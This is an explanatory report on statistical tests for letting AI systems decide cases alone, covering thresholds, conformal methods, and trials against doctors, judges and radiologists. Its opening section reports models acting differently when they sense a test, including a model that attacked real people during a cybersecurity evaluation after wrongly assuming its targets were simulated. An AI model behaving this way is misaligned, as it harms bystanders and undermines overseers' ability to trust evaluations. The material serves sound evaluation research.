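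Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that awareness of being tested affects some of the model's choices. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge connected internal signs of this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

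Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But such failures should not be dismissed as products of the test, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

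If testers knew the size of the effect, they could allow for it as they would for a change in the mix of cases. An agent that might err five times as often in use as in the test would need about 1,500 error-free test cases, instead of 299, to meet a 1% standard. But the same line affected the two Fable models so differently that a correction measured on one version may be useless for the next.

A more practical fix is to make the test resemble real use, and then check whether the model treats the two alike. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the task itself makes the model suspect a test, the same task will do so in use, and the results can still carry over. They may not carry over if the suspicion comes from clues that exist only in the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore compares how often the Beam model mentions being in a test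 during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. This check takes little effort, but it misses cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. In Williams and colleagues' replays, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, an AI judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

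Researchers with access to a model's internals can also alter its activations so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. An insurer that rents its model from another company usually can't do this, but it can run past claims through the same software, in the same format and with the same instructions as live ones. This requires keeping a faithful copy of its claims system for testing.

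## Experiments that choose which cases the AI handles alone

A claims agent that gets 8% of claims wrong fails a 5% standard, but it may be reliable on the claims it is most confident about. Under selective automation, the agent decides alone when its confidence score reaches the handover threshold, and people decide the rest. The standard then applies only to the claims that nobody reviews. Researchers call this approach "selective prediction", the automation rate "coverage", and the error rate among unreviewed cases "selective risk".

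Suppose Allianz runs its agent on 1,000 test claims and has experts check every decision:

| Handover threshold | Claims the agent decides alone | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 9.6% |

With a 5% standard, the 95% threshold passes and lets the agent decide 40% of claims alone. The 90% threshold fails, although its observed error rate is 4%. However, each bound is valid only if Allianz chose its threshold before looking at the results.

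### Why choosing the best threshold breaks a 95% claim

If the tolerated error rate is 5%, a threshold fixed in advance passes when the agent makes no errors in 59 unreviewed decisions. An agent with a 5% error rate would do this just under 5% of the time.

Suppose the agent's confidence scores are useless, so its error rate is 5% at every threshold, and the tester tries three thresholds. The strictest covers 59 claims and passes only if the agent makes no errors, the next covers 93 and allows one error, and the loosest covers 124 and allows two. Each has just under a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 9.3%.

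The increase is fairly small because these three thresholds share most of their claims. If Allianz instead tested 20 separate types of claim, each with a 5% error rate and 59 decisions, there would be a 63% chance that at least one type would pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25%, which takes 117 error-free decisions instead of 59. The requirement grows slowly after that, reaching 149 with 100 thresholds. In the table above, the 95% threshold has a p-value of 0.0094. It would pass as one of four candidates, where the limit is 0.0125, but fail as one of 20, where the limit is 0.0025.

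Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often uncorrected thresholds fail. They used two models, Laya and Jev, which choose among options that the user describes in words and give each option a probability. They ran 190 evaluations and repeated each with thousands of random calibration samples, the labelled cases used to set a threshold. When they chose the threshold by its observed accuracy, accuracy fell below the promised level too often in 147 evaluations. Learn then Test, which corrects for trying several thresholds, kept such failures within the allowed rate in all 190. Some of that difference must arise because the simple method makes no allowance for chance, even with a single threshold.

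### From guaranteed risk to conformal risk control

A tester with 5,000 cases could place the threshold at any of 5,000 scores, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would be severe. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that needs a smaller correction, called selection with guaranteed risk. The method sorts the cases by confidence score and calculates the exact upper bound on the error rate at the middle one. If the bound is below the limit, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise it tries a higher one. Searching 5,000 cases this way takes 13 steps, so the method divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound by 13 instead of 5,000.

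They applied it at 99.9% confidence to a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right on 93.5% of them. With a 1% limit, the network could classify 78.6% of held-out photographs alone, and it got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it could classify 96.0% alone. The proof has a gap because each step's threshold depends on earlier results from the same data, and dividing by 13 does not fully account for this.

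*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by having the tester list the candidate thresholds in advance. The tester calculates a p-value for each one, then applies a correction that keeps the chance of approving even one bad threshold at or below 5%. The tester can then pick whichever approved threshold automates the most cases, without testing it on new data. The method also handles errors of different sizes, such as the percentage by which a payment is wrong.

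Bonferroni is one suitable correction, but fixed-sequence testing usually lets the tester approve more thresholds. The tester starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% significance level, because the tester can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and that happens at most 5% of the time. In the Allianz example, the p-values are 0.006 at the 99% threshold, 0.009 at 95% and 0.13 at 90%. The tester would therefore approve the 95% threshold, no matter how many looser ones were on the list.

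The tester has to fix the order of the thresholds beforehand, and a poor starting point can waste the whole test. If the test starts with the strictest threshold and only 50 claims meet it, that threshold fails even with no errors, and the search ends there.

Conformal risk control, which followed in 2024, gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the share of cases that the AI decides alone and gets wrong, averaged over all the calibration samples the tester might have drawn. If k of n calibration cases are such errors, the rule accepts a threshold when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at or below the limit. With a 5% limit, 19 cases without an error are enough, whereas a test at 95% confidence needs 59. But a threshold with a 10% error rate would produce no errors in 19 cases about 14% of the time. A company that drew such a sample would be using a threshold with twice the allowed error rate, even though the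 average over all possible samples was within the limit.

Conformal risk control also requires a measure of error that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all cases that the AI releases and gets wrong meets this requirement, but the error rate among released cases doesn't, because a stricter threshold can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

### Choosing among 30 rules for financial questions

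*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) extends Learn then Test to an AI system that revises its own answers. One model answers a question about a company's financial report, and a second model scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model revises its answer until the score reaches a threshold. If it runs out of attempts first, an expert takes over. Three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and limits of one to ten attempts give 30 possible rules.

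Accuracy rose from 53.6% at the first attempt to 88.7% at the tenth, so releasing all the answers from the tenth attempt would still exceed the 5% error limit that Cho and Sun set. Extra attempts also create more chances for the second model to accept a wrong answer. On a set of harder questions, 13.5% of the answers that reached a score of 0.90 at the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached it later.

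Their procedure has four steps:

1. Assign each pilot question to one of the three thresholds at random and run the system until an answer reaches it or ten attempts have failed. An expert then marks each passing answer as right or wrong. A different threshold might release a different answer to the same question, so a judgement made at one threshold can't generally count for another. It can count for several attempt limits, however. If an answer passes at the third attempt, every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more would release it.
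2. For each rule, calculate the exact binomial p-value against the 5% limit.
3. Apply a weighted Holm correction. Cho and Sun allow a 10% chance of approving any bad rule, so their confidence level is 90%. Each of the three ten-attempt rules gets a ninth of that 10%, because they automate the most questions, and the other 27 rules share the rest. The tester starts with the rule whose p-value is lowest relative to its share. If it passes, the remaining rules divide its share among them, and the tester continues until one fails.
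4. Among the approved rules, choose the one that automates the most questions. If no rule passes, experts answer everything.

A ten-attempt rule that comes first in this order needs 88 error-free answers. It would need only 45 if it were the sole candidate.

Cho and Sun repeated the procedure 30 times for each number of expert judgements and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 held-out questions:

| Expert judgements | Average automation rate | Error rate among released answers |
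|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The average automation rate rises smoothly with the number of judgements, but a single organisation would jump from automating none of its questions to automating a quarter of them. The procedure approved a rule in only three of the 30 repetitions with 1,000 judgements, and in 29 with 5,000. The approved rule was always the same one. It required a perfect score within ten attempts and automated 25% of the held-out questions.

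The error rate stays steady for the same reason. This rule released 250 held-out answers and got three wrong, and the repetitions mostly count those same three errors again. Three errors in 250 give an upper bound of about 3.1% at 95% confidence, so the rule meets the 5% limit, but its error rate is much less certain than the repeated 1.20% suggests.

The procedure needed so many judgements partly because experts spent most of their time on answers from the looser thresholds. Those thresholds released more than 80% of questions, while the perfect-score rule released 25%, so at most about 13% of the judgements concerned the rule the procedure chose. If checking an answer takes as long as a later review, the rule must be applied to another 20,000 questions before it saves as much expert time as the 5,000 judgements took.

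Cho and Sun compared this with a shortcut that needs no experts and releases an answer after three or five high scores in a row. With a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95, the shortcut automated 77% to 87% of questions, with error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%. A rule with a true error rate of 5% could easily produce the lowest rate, which is about 44 errors in 769 answers, but the highest is clearly over the limit. Requiring repeated perfect scores met the limit but automated at most 1.3% of questions.

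On the harder questions, the procedure approved nothing at the 5% limit, even with 800 judgements. The perfect-score rule got 1.48% wrong in the full set of calibration questions, but the 800 judgements included too few of its answers to show that it met the limit. Rules with error rates close to the limit need many more judgements. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a rule whose error rate was five percentage points below the limit needed 600 judgements for a 90% chance of reaching the target automation rate, while a rule one point below needed 16,300.

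In the financial study, the "expert" judgements came from a corrected benchmark answer key that was checked with AI help. Cho and Sun dropped 377 questions whose answers were unclear, but real experts would have to judge such questions too and would sometimes disagree.

### Freezing the threshold and testing it on new cases

A tester who chooses a threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another doesn't need to correct for the thresholds tried earlier. Chatrath and colleagues did this in their clinical study of 16 AI systems. To meet the 76% target, Sonnet 5 needed human review of 29.6% of cases, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's confidence scores also better separated right answers from wrong ones. On the cases used to set the thresholds, its right answers had higher scores than its wrong ones in about 68% of comparisons, against 60% for GPT-5.4.

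A threshold that only just meets a target on the first set of cases will often miss it on the second, held-out set. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points. Across all the systems and targets they tried, 95% of these thresholds qualified on the held-out set, compared with 46% without the margin.

Their reliability figure combines measured AI decisions with reviewers who they assumed were right 90% of the time. Separating the two gives a very different picture of the AI:

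| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined success rate | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Part assumed from reviewers | 26.6 points | 35.3 points |
| Part measured from the AI | 59.0 points | 47.5 points |
| AI's error rate on unreviewed cases | 16% | 22% |
| Upper bound on that error rate at 95% confidence | 21% | 27% |

On the cases that nobody reviews, neither system comes near a 5% standard.

With the chosen thresholds, Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 80.5% of the time. If reviewers had been right 80% of the time, Chatrath and colleagues would have chosen stricter thresholds, raising the share of reviewed cases to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Reviewers get the cases that are hard for the AI, so a clinician who is right on 90% of all cases may do worse on these.

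Two other systems failed in different ways. GLM-5.2 had a combined success rate of 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but its lower confidence bound was 72.5%. It sent only 10.9% of cases to people, too few for even perfect reviewers to have raised that bound to 76%. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence scores, none of which made a workable threshold, so it qualified only by sending every case to a person.

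Changing the definition of success had an even larger effect. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting a correct verdict as a failure if the AI had made a serious mistake in reaching it. Under this definition, neither Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.4 could decide any cases alone and still meet the target.

The 95% confidence level applies to each system separately. A hospital that tests all 16 systems and picks the one that needs the least review is choosing the best of many results, just as with thresholds, so it needs to either correct for the number of systems tested or test the chosen system on fresh cases.

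### A threshold that changes as cases arrive

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes CARE, a system that updates both the AI's predictions and the threshold as people review cases, whereas a frozen threshold makes no use of later reviews. CARE handles yes-or-no questions, such as whether a planned driving manoeuvre ends in a collision. It learns where the AI and the reviewers tend to disagree and corrects the AI's predictions on similar cases. The AI decides a case if the corrected confidence score is above the current threshold, and a person decides it otherwise.

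Reviewers mostly see cases the AI was unsure about, so their sample is unrepresentative. CARE therefore sends some extra cases to people at random, with known probabilities, and gives more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected. In the simplest version, a case with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts five times as much as one with a one-in-two chance.

With a 5% limit on errors on videos of workplace hazards, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to people, while a method with a fixed threshold sent 57.1%. Across four datasets, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with.

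CARE keeps the average error rate below the limit at every point in time, but that average includes decisions made by people. Zhang and colleagues assume those decisions are always right, and their experiments used the answer key in place of human decisions. If people decide 21.7% of cases perfectly, an overall error rate of 5% allows the AI to get 6.4% of its cases wrong. If people decided 80% of cases, the same overall rate would allow the AI to get a quarter of the rest wrong. An insurer that wanted at most 5% errors on unreviewed claims, and expected to automate 60% of claims, would have to set CARE's overall limit at 3%.

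As with conformal risk control, the guarantee is an average over the data CARE might have received, so it doesn't provide 95% confidence in the threshold a particular insurer ends up with. CARE allows for changes in its own model, but its guarantee assumes that new claims keep coming from the same mix.

A frozen threshold is easier to defend to a regulator because the insurer can point to one rule and one test. CARE's approach makes more sense when reviews are expensive and the insurer will keep paying for some of them anyway.

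### What confidence scores have to get right

To check whether a model's scores are calibrated, researchers usually sort answers into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of answers that are right. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error. Brom and Weigang stress that calibration applies to groups of answers and not to any single one.

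A tested threshold doesn't need calibrated scores. If only 96% of a model's answers with scores above 99% are right, the test will measure a 4% error rate. The scores only have to rank cases well enough to separate likely errors from likely successes. If they rank cases poorly, fewer cases qualify for automation, but the test still limits the error rate among those that do.

The threshold fails if the relationship between scores and errors in use differs from that in the data used to set it. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on English requests, with a promised accuracy of 95%, and then applied it in 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). Accuracy reached 95% in eight of them. Thresholds set on clean text also fell short of their promised accuracy when requests contained ordinary typing mistakes, and a single typo could change a decision to which the model had given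 a probability of 0.9999. On two new sets of about 3,000 English and Portuguese requests, even Learn then Test and similar methods fell short of the promised accuracy in two of six cases.

Scores with the same name can also mean different things. Laya reports the probability p of its preferred option as its "answer confidence". Jev's confidence figure rescales p according to the number of options, k:

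(k × p − 1) / (k − 1)

For a yes-or-no question, a probability of 95% appears as 95% in Laya and 90% in Jev. A company that switched from Laya to Jev and kept a 95% threshold would unintentionally require a probability of 97.5%.

Lonkar adds that calibration has to hold for the decision the software makes. Suppose a program reads 20 fields on an invoice with 99% confidence in each. If errors are independent, it reads the whole invoice correctly only 82% of the time, so a 99% threshold on fields would be far too lenient for paying invoices automatically.

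### Weak groups and critical errors

Learn then Test and conformal risk control both limit risk, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines as a loss averaged over the whole mix of test cases. This average can hide a group that the AI handles badly. Suppose 90% of an agent's unreviewed claims involve one policy and have a 2% error rate, while the other 10% involve several policies and have a 30% error rate. The overall error rate is 4.8%, so the agent meets a 5% standard. If it gives every claim a confidence score of 95.2%, its scores are also perfectly calibrated overall.

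To protect customers with several policies, the insurer has to test their claims separately. Meeting the 5% standard for these claims takes at least 59 error-free decisions. They make up a tenth of unreviewed claims, so an ordinary sample would need about 590 unreviewed claims to include 59 of them. For a group that made up 1%, it would need about 5,900, so collecting extra cases from small groups is usually cheaper.

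Zhang and colleagues report that fixed thresholds can widen the differences between groups. When they divided driving scenarios into six groups by collision risk and prediction error, CARE's average error rate stayed below 5% in all six. But their proof covers only the overall average, so an insurer would still have to check each group.

Lonkar also proves that any weighted average of quality measures can rank a system above one that does better on a critical measure. He avoids this by setting a separate limit for each type of critical error, but warns that several 95% bounds don't add up to a joint 95% guarantee. With five types of error, all five bounds might hold together as little as 75% of the time. Testing each type at 99% restores the joint guarantee, but raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 0.1% limit from 2,995 to 4,603.

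The insurer doesn't need this correction if it releases the agent only when all five error types pass. An agent that exceeds one limit would still have to pass the test for that type, which happens at most 5% of the time, so separate 95% tests are enough to control false acceptance. The insurer does need joint bounds if it publishes all five bounds together, adds them up to estimate its losses, or picks out the types that passed.

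If all five types have the same limit, the insurer can also count a claim as failed when it contains any critical error. After 2,995 claims without one, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failed claims is 0.1%. No single type can have a higher rate than all five combined, so this bound holds for all five types at once without testing more claims.

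## Trials that compare the AI with human decision-makers

Many organisations would rather require an AI to perform at least as well as the people it replaces than set a fixed limit on its error rate, such as 5%. The human comparison is easy to explain but harder to test, because testers have to measure the human error rate as well as the AI's.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

In a superiority test, the null hypothesis is that the AI makes at least as many errors as people do. An AI that is exactly as good as people would pass only 5% of the time at 95% confidence, so this is the wrong test for "at least as good". A non-inferiority test lets the AI be slightly worse than people, within a margin that the testers fix in advance. Its null hypothesis is that the AI's error rate exceeds the human rate by the margin or more. The AI passes if the upper confidence bound on the difference in error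 rates (AI minus human) is below the margin.

The cost rule is one way to choose the margin. Under this rule, the AI's error rate can exceed the human rate by up to the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, the margin is two percentage points.

Suppose claims handlers and the agent are both wrong 2% of the time. If Allianz knew the handlers' rate exactly, it could test the agent against a fixed 4% limit, and about 480 claims would give an 80% chance of passing. If it has to estimate the handlers' rate too, it needs 600 to 700 claims decided by the agent and as many decided by handlers. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances, so uncertainty about the handlers adds to uncertainty about the agent. If handlers get 13 of 650 claims wrong, their observed error rate is 2%, but their true rate could plausibly be from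 1.1% to 3.4%. Showing that the agent is better than the handlers would take about 1,800 claims in each group, even if its true error rate were 1%.

Failing a superiority test doesn't show that two error rates are equal. In an interim analysis of MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammogram reading, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and radiologists without it found 5.1. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052) and that the researchers reported it as evidence that detection had not declined. That conclusion is sound only because the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, which leaves little room for a decline. A much smaller trial could also have found no significant difference, even if the true difference were large.

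Margins can also add up over successive updates. If a developer compares each new version only with the last one and allows a 5% relative loss in detection each time, five updates could reduce detection by 23%. Comparing every version with the original human standard prevents this.

### Replacing one doctor at a time

*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compares an algorithm with each doctor separately. The data come from a Chinese programme of free health checks for couples planning a pregnancy, in which doctors predicted whether a birth would be abnormal. The paper describes each doctor's record by sensitivity, the share of abnormal births the doctor flagged, and the false-alarm rate, the share of normal births the doctor wrongly flagged.

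The algorithm gives each couple a risk score. Lowering the threshold for flagging a couple catches more abnormal births but raises more false alarms. Plotting this trade-off at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The algorithm beats a doctor if some point on the curve has a higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than the doctor.

A doctor's true sensitivity and false-alarm rate are uncertain, so Feng and colleagues draw a 95% confidence ellipse around the observed pair. They replace the doctor only if a single point on the curve beats every point in the ellipse. That point must therefore beat an imaginary doctor with the ellipse's highest sensitivity and its lowest false-alarm rate.

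For example, suppose a doctor saw 400 couples, flagged six of the 20 abnormal births (30%) and wrongly flagged 76 of the 380 normal ones (20%). The algorithm would need a sensitivity of at least 55% and a false-alarm rate of at most 15%. If the doctor had the same rates over 4,000 couples, a sensitivity of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 18.4% would be enough. An algorithm with a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 18% would therefore replace the doctor who saw 4,000 couples but not the one who saw 400, even though the two doctors perform equally well.

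Feng and colleagues also propose a Bayesian rule. They use the doctor's record and a prior with almost no weight to simulate many plausible pairs of values for the doctor's true sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The AI replaces the doctor if a single point on its ROC curve beats at least 95% of those pairs. This rule is less strict because a doctor is unlikely to have both the highest plausible sensitivity and the lowest plausible false-alarm rate.

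They applied both rules to 584 doctors with more than 300 patients each, and kept 30% of the 584,181 cases aside to measure the results:

| Who makes the predictions | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 584 doctors | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Algorithm replaces 175 doctors (confidence region) | 33.3% | 20.2% |
| Algorithm replaces 269 doctors (Bayesian rule) | 33.2% | 18.6% |

The confidence-region row uses the thresholds that favour sensitivity. Thresholds that favour fewer false alarms gave 29.7% and 18.4%.

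Both rules put the burden of proof on the algorithm. When Feng and colleagues reversed it, so that doctors kept their role only if the data showed that they beat the algorithm, only six or seven of the 584 kept it. For more than half the doctors, the outcome depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Feng and colleagues also found that the original rules were significantly more likely to replace doctors with more patients, although these doctors were not significantly better or worse at prediction.

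Comparing the algorithm with the average doctor would have been misleading. Suppose an algorithm has a sensitivity of 50% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 80% at 30%, and 90% at 50%. One doctor matches it at the 10% rate and another at the 50% rate, so each is exactly as good as the algorithm. Their average sensitivity is 70% and their average false-alarm rate is 30%, which makes the algorithm look ten points better. Averaging doctors who differ only in caution always makes them look worse than the algorithm, because the curve of sensitivity against false-alarm rate bends.

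The test assumes that each doctor weighs missed cases against false alarms in the same way for every patient, and the data don't record how serious each abnormal birth was. The data may also be unfair to some doctors, because a warning counts as a false alarm if a couple acted on it and then had a healthy baby.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions create a harder version of this problem. If a judge releases someone, the court later learns whether that person was arrested again, but if the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what would have happened after an unconditional release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects insurers, who may never find out that a claim they refused as fraudulent was genuine.

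Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025) developed a method that, despite this gap, can compare the decisions of a person alone, a person with AI advice and an AI alone. They applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge in each arrestee's case saw the recommendation of a scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA recommended either release or cash bail.

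Randomisation solves the problem for the first two. Suppose each group has 1,000 arrestees. We don't know how many would commit no crime if released, but the number should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the recommendation and 620 with it, the recommendation has prevented about 20 unnecessary bail demands.

The data give only a range for the difference in error rates between the AI alone and the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports that the judge and the PSA agreed in 659 of the 943 cases where the judge saw no recommendation. In another 195, the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge demanded bail and the PSA recommended release, so the outcome of release is unknown. The PSA was wrong in all 89 if everyone would have committed a crime after release,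 and the judge was wrong in all 89 if no one would have. The difference between the two error rates can therefore vary by about 19 percentage points (2 × 89/943). Combining the two randomised groups narrows the range somewhat.

The trial's interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but didn't significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail demands substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, while the difference in missed reoffenders was generally not significant. When both errors are weighed together, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail demand is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. They don't favour the PSA at any weighting Ben-Michael and colleagues considered, including those that treat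 one error as 100 times as bad as the other.

They also tried Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, on the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge. That model is now far behind the best ones, so the result is little evidence of what a current model would do. But the method can test any AI on the old cases without a new trial, because it only needs the AI's recommendation for each one.

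### AI that reads eye photographs alone

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Of the 819 who could be fully analysed, 198 had more than mild disease. The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system correctly detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears.

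| | Null value tested | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The targets are the performance levels the researchers assumed when calculating the sample size. They tested only whether the results ruled out the lower null values, which they did. Abràmoff and colleagues nevertheless describe the sensitivity as exceeding a "superiority endpoint" of 85%. The estimate exceeded 85%, but the interval extends well below it. The system caught 173 of the 198 cases, and an exact test against 85% gives a p-value of about 0.2. The trial therefore showed a sensitivity above 75%, but its results are also compatible with the system missing 18% of cases. For specificity, the whole interval is above the target.

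Forty participants had no reference diagnosis, so as a check the researchers assumed that the AI was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, still entirely above 75%.

This trial compared the AI's diagnoses with those of a specialist reading centre, which used better photographs and additional scans. It did not test doctors alongside the AI. The comparison with doctors comes from earlier studies, in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same kind of reference. If those figures apply to this trial, a system with a sensitivity above 75% is also more sensitive than the typical ophthalmologist, but different patients and methods could account for part of the gap.

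A newer system, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the three studies behind the system's two FDA clearances. The first screened 531 people, with goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. The system achieved 93.0% and 91.4%, and the lower ends of both intervals (83.3% and 88.2%) were above the goals, so this is stronger evidence than IDx-DR had, although it rests on few cases. The published percentages imply that only 57 participants had the disease and that the system missed four of them. In the two studies with a handheld camera, the intervals for sensitivity started at 79% and 80%. As with IDx-DR, a reading centre provided the reference, and the system was not compared with clinicians.

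### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The strongest recent trial of AI clearing scans without a radiologist is AITIC, which ran in Córdoba, Spain, and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the design. Two radiologists read each of 31,301 women's scans without AI, and an AI system separately scored the same scans from 1 to 10. The AI cleared scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial's margin was a 5% relative difference in both the cancer detection rate and the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests).

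The AI strategy cleared 19,917 scans with no human reader. It found 228 cancers against 198 for standard reading, an increase of 15.2%. The 95% interval ran from 6.6% to 24.4%, according to the abstract on cancer.fr, the French cancer institute's website, so detection was both non-inferior and superior. Testing superiority after non-inferiority needs no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason that fixed-sequence testing of thresholds needs none. But recalls rose by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%). That whole interval is above the 5% margin, so the AI strategy recalled too many women by the trial's own standard.

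The trial needed far fewer women because it applied both strategies to the same scans. Both strategies found 174 of the cancers, so the difference between them comes only from the 24 found by standard reading alone and the 54 found by the AI strategy alone. With separate groups of women, each group would have needed to be about 5.5 times as large as the whole trial to measure the difference equally well.

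Radiologists found the extra cancers in scans they read with AI support, because a scan cleared as normal can't lead to a detection. The extra cancers therefore don't show that the AI was better than radiologists when it acted alone. Removing the human readers could only reduce detections, and the AI missed 11 cancers that standard reading caught. This is a rate of 0.55 per 1,000 cleared scans, with an upper bound of 0.91 at 95% confidence. The AI would pass if a screening programme tolerated one such miss per 1,000.

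However, nine of the 11 misses were in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that accounted for slightly under half the cleared scans. For tomosynthesis alone, the miss rate is about 1.0 per 1,000, with an upper bound of about 1.7, so the AI would fail. These figures also exclude any cancers that both strategies missed. These appear later as interval cancers, which women discover between screenings, and AITIC's paired design couldn't attribute them to either strategy.

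Comparing interval cancer rates takes a very large randomised trial. MASAI's final analysis covered 105,915 women, and epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. With only about 175 interval cancers, the trial could not rule out an 18% increase, but its margin allowed an increase that large, so the result counts as non-inferior. MASAI tested AI as an aid to radiologists, so a similar trial in which AI clears most scans alone would be far more useful here.

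*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography AI, working alone, with the first radiologist to read each scan in Britain's National Health Service. The study used 115,973 past mammograms, 39 months of follow-up and a 5% non-inferiority margin. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the radiologists. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%, which counted as non-inferior.

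A 5% margin allows a much larger increase in one of these trials than in the other. With a specificity of 95.2%, it would let the false-alarm rate double from 4.8% to nearly 10%. AITIC applied the margin to recalls, where it allows a rise from 4.8% to only about 5.0%. AITIC's false-alarm rate rose from 4.2% to 4.8%, so the strategy that failed on recalls would easily have passed on specificity. A margin needs to be translated into the number of people it would affect.

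TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for an AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The article cites PRAIM, a study of Vara's AI described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. PRAIM covered 463,094 women in Germany, 260,739 of them screened with AI support, and the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group. Radiologists remained responsible for every scan and chose when to use the AI, so the study is good evidence for the AI as an assistant but doesn't measure how many cancers it would miss if no radiologist read the scans.

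### Which people and which errors

The Google study mainly compared the AI with the first reader, but the British programme doesn't rely on that reader alone. Suppose two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers, and a scan counts as suspicious if either flags it. If their misses were independent, they would together miss 4%. An AI as good as one of them would miss 20% if it replaced both. Radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the real gap is smaller, but the fair comparison is still with whatever arrangement the AI would replace, as in AITIC.

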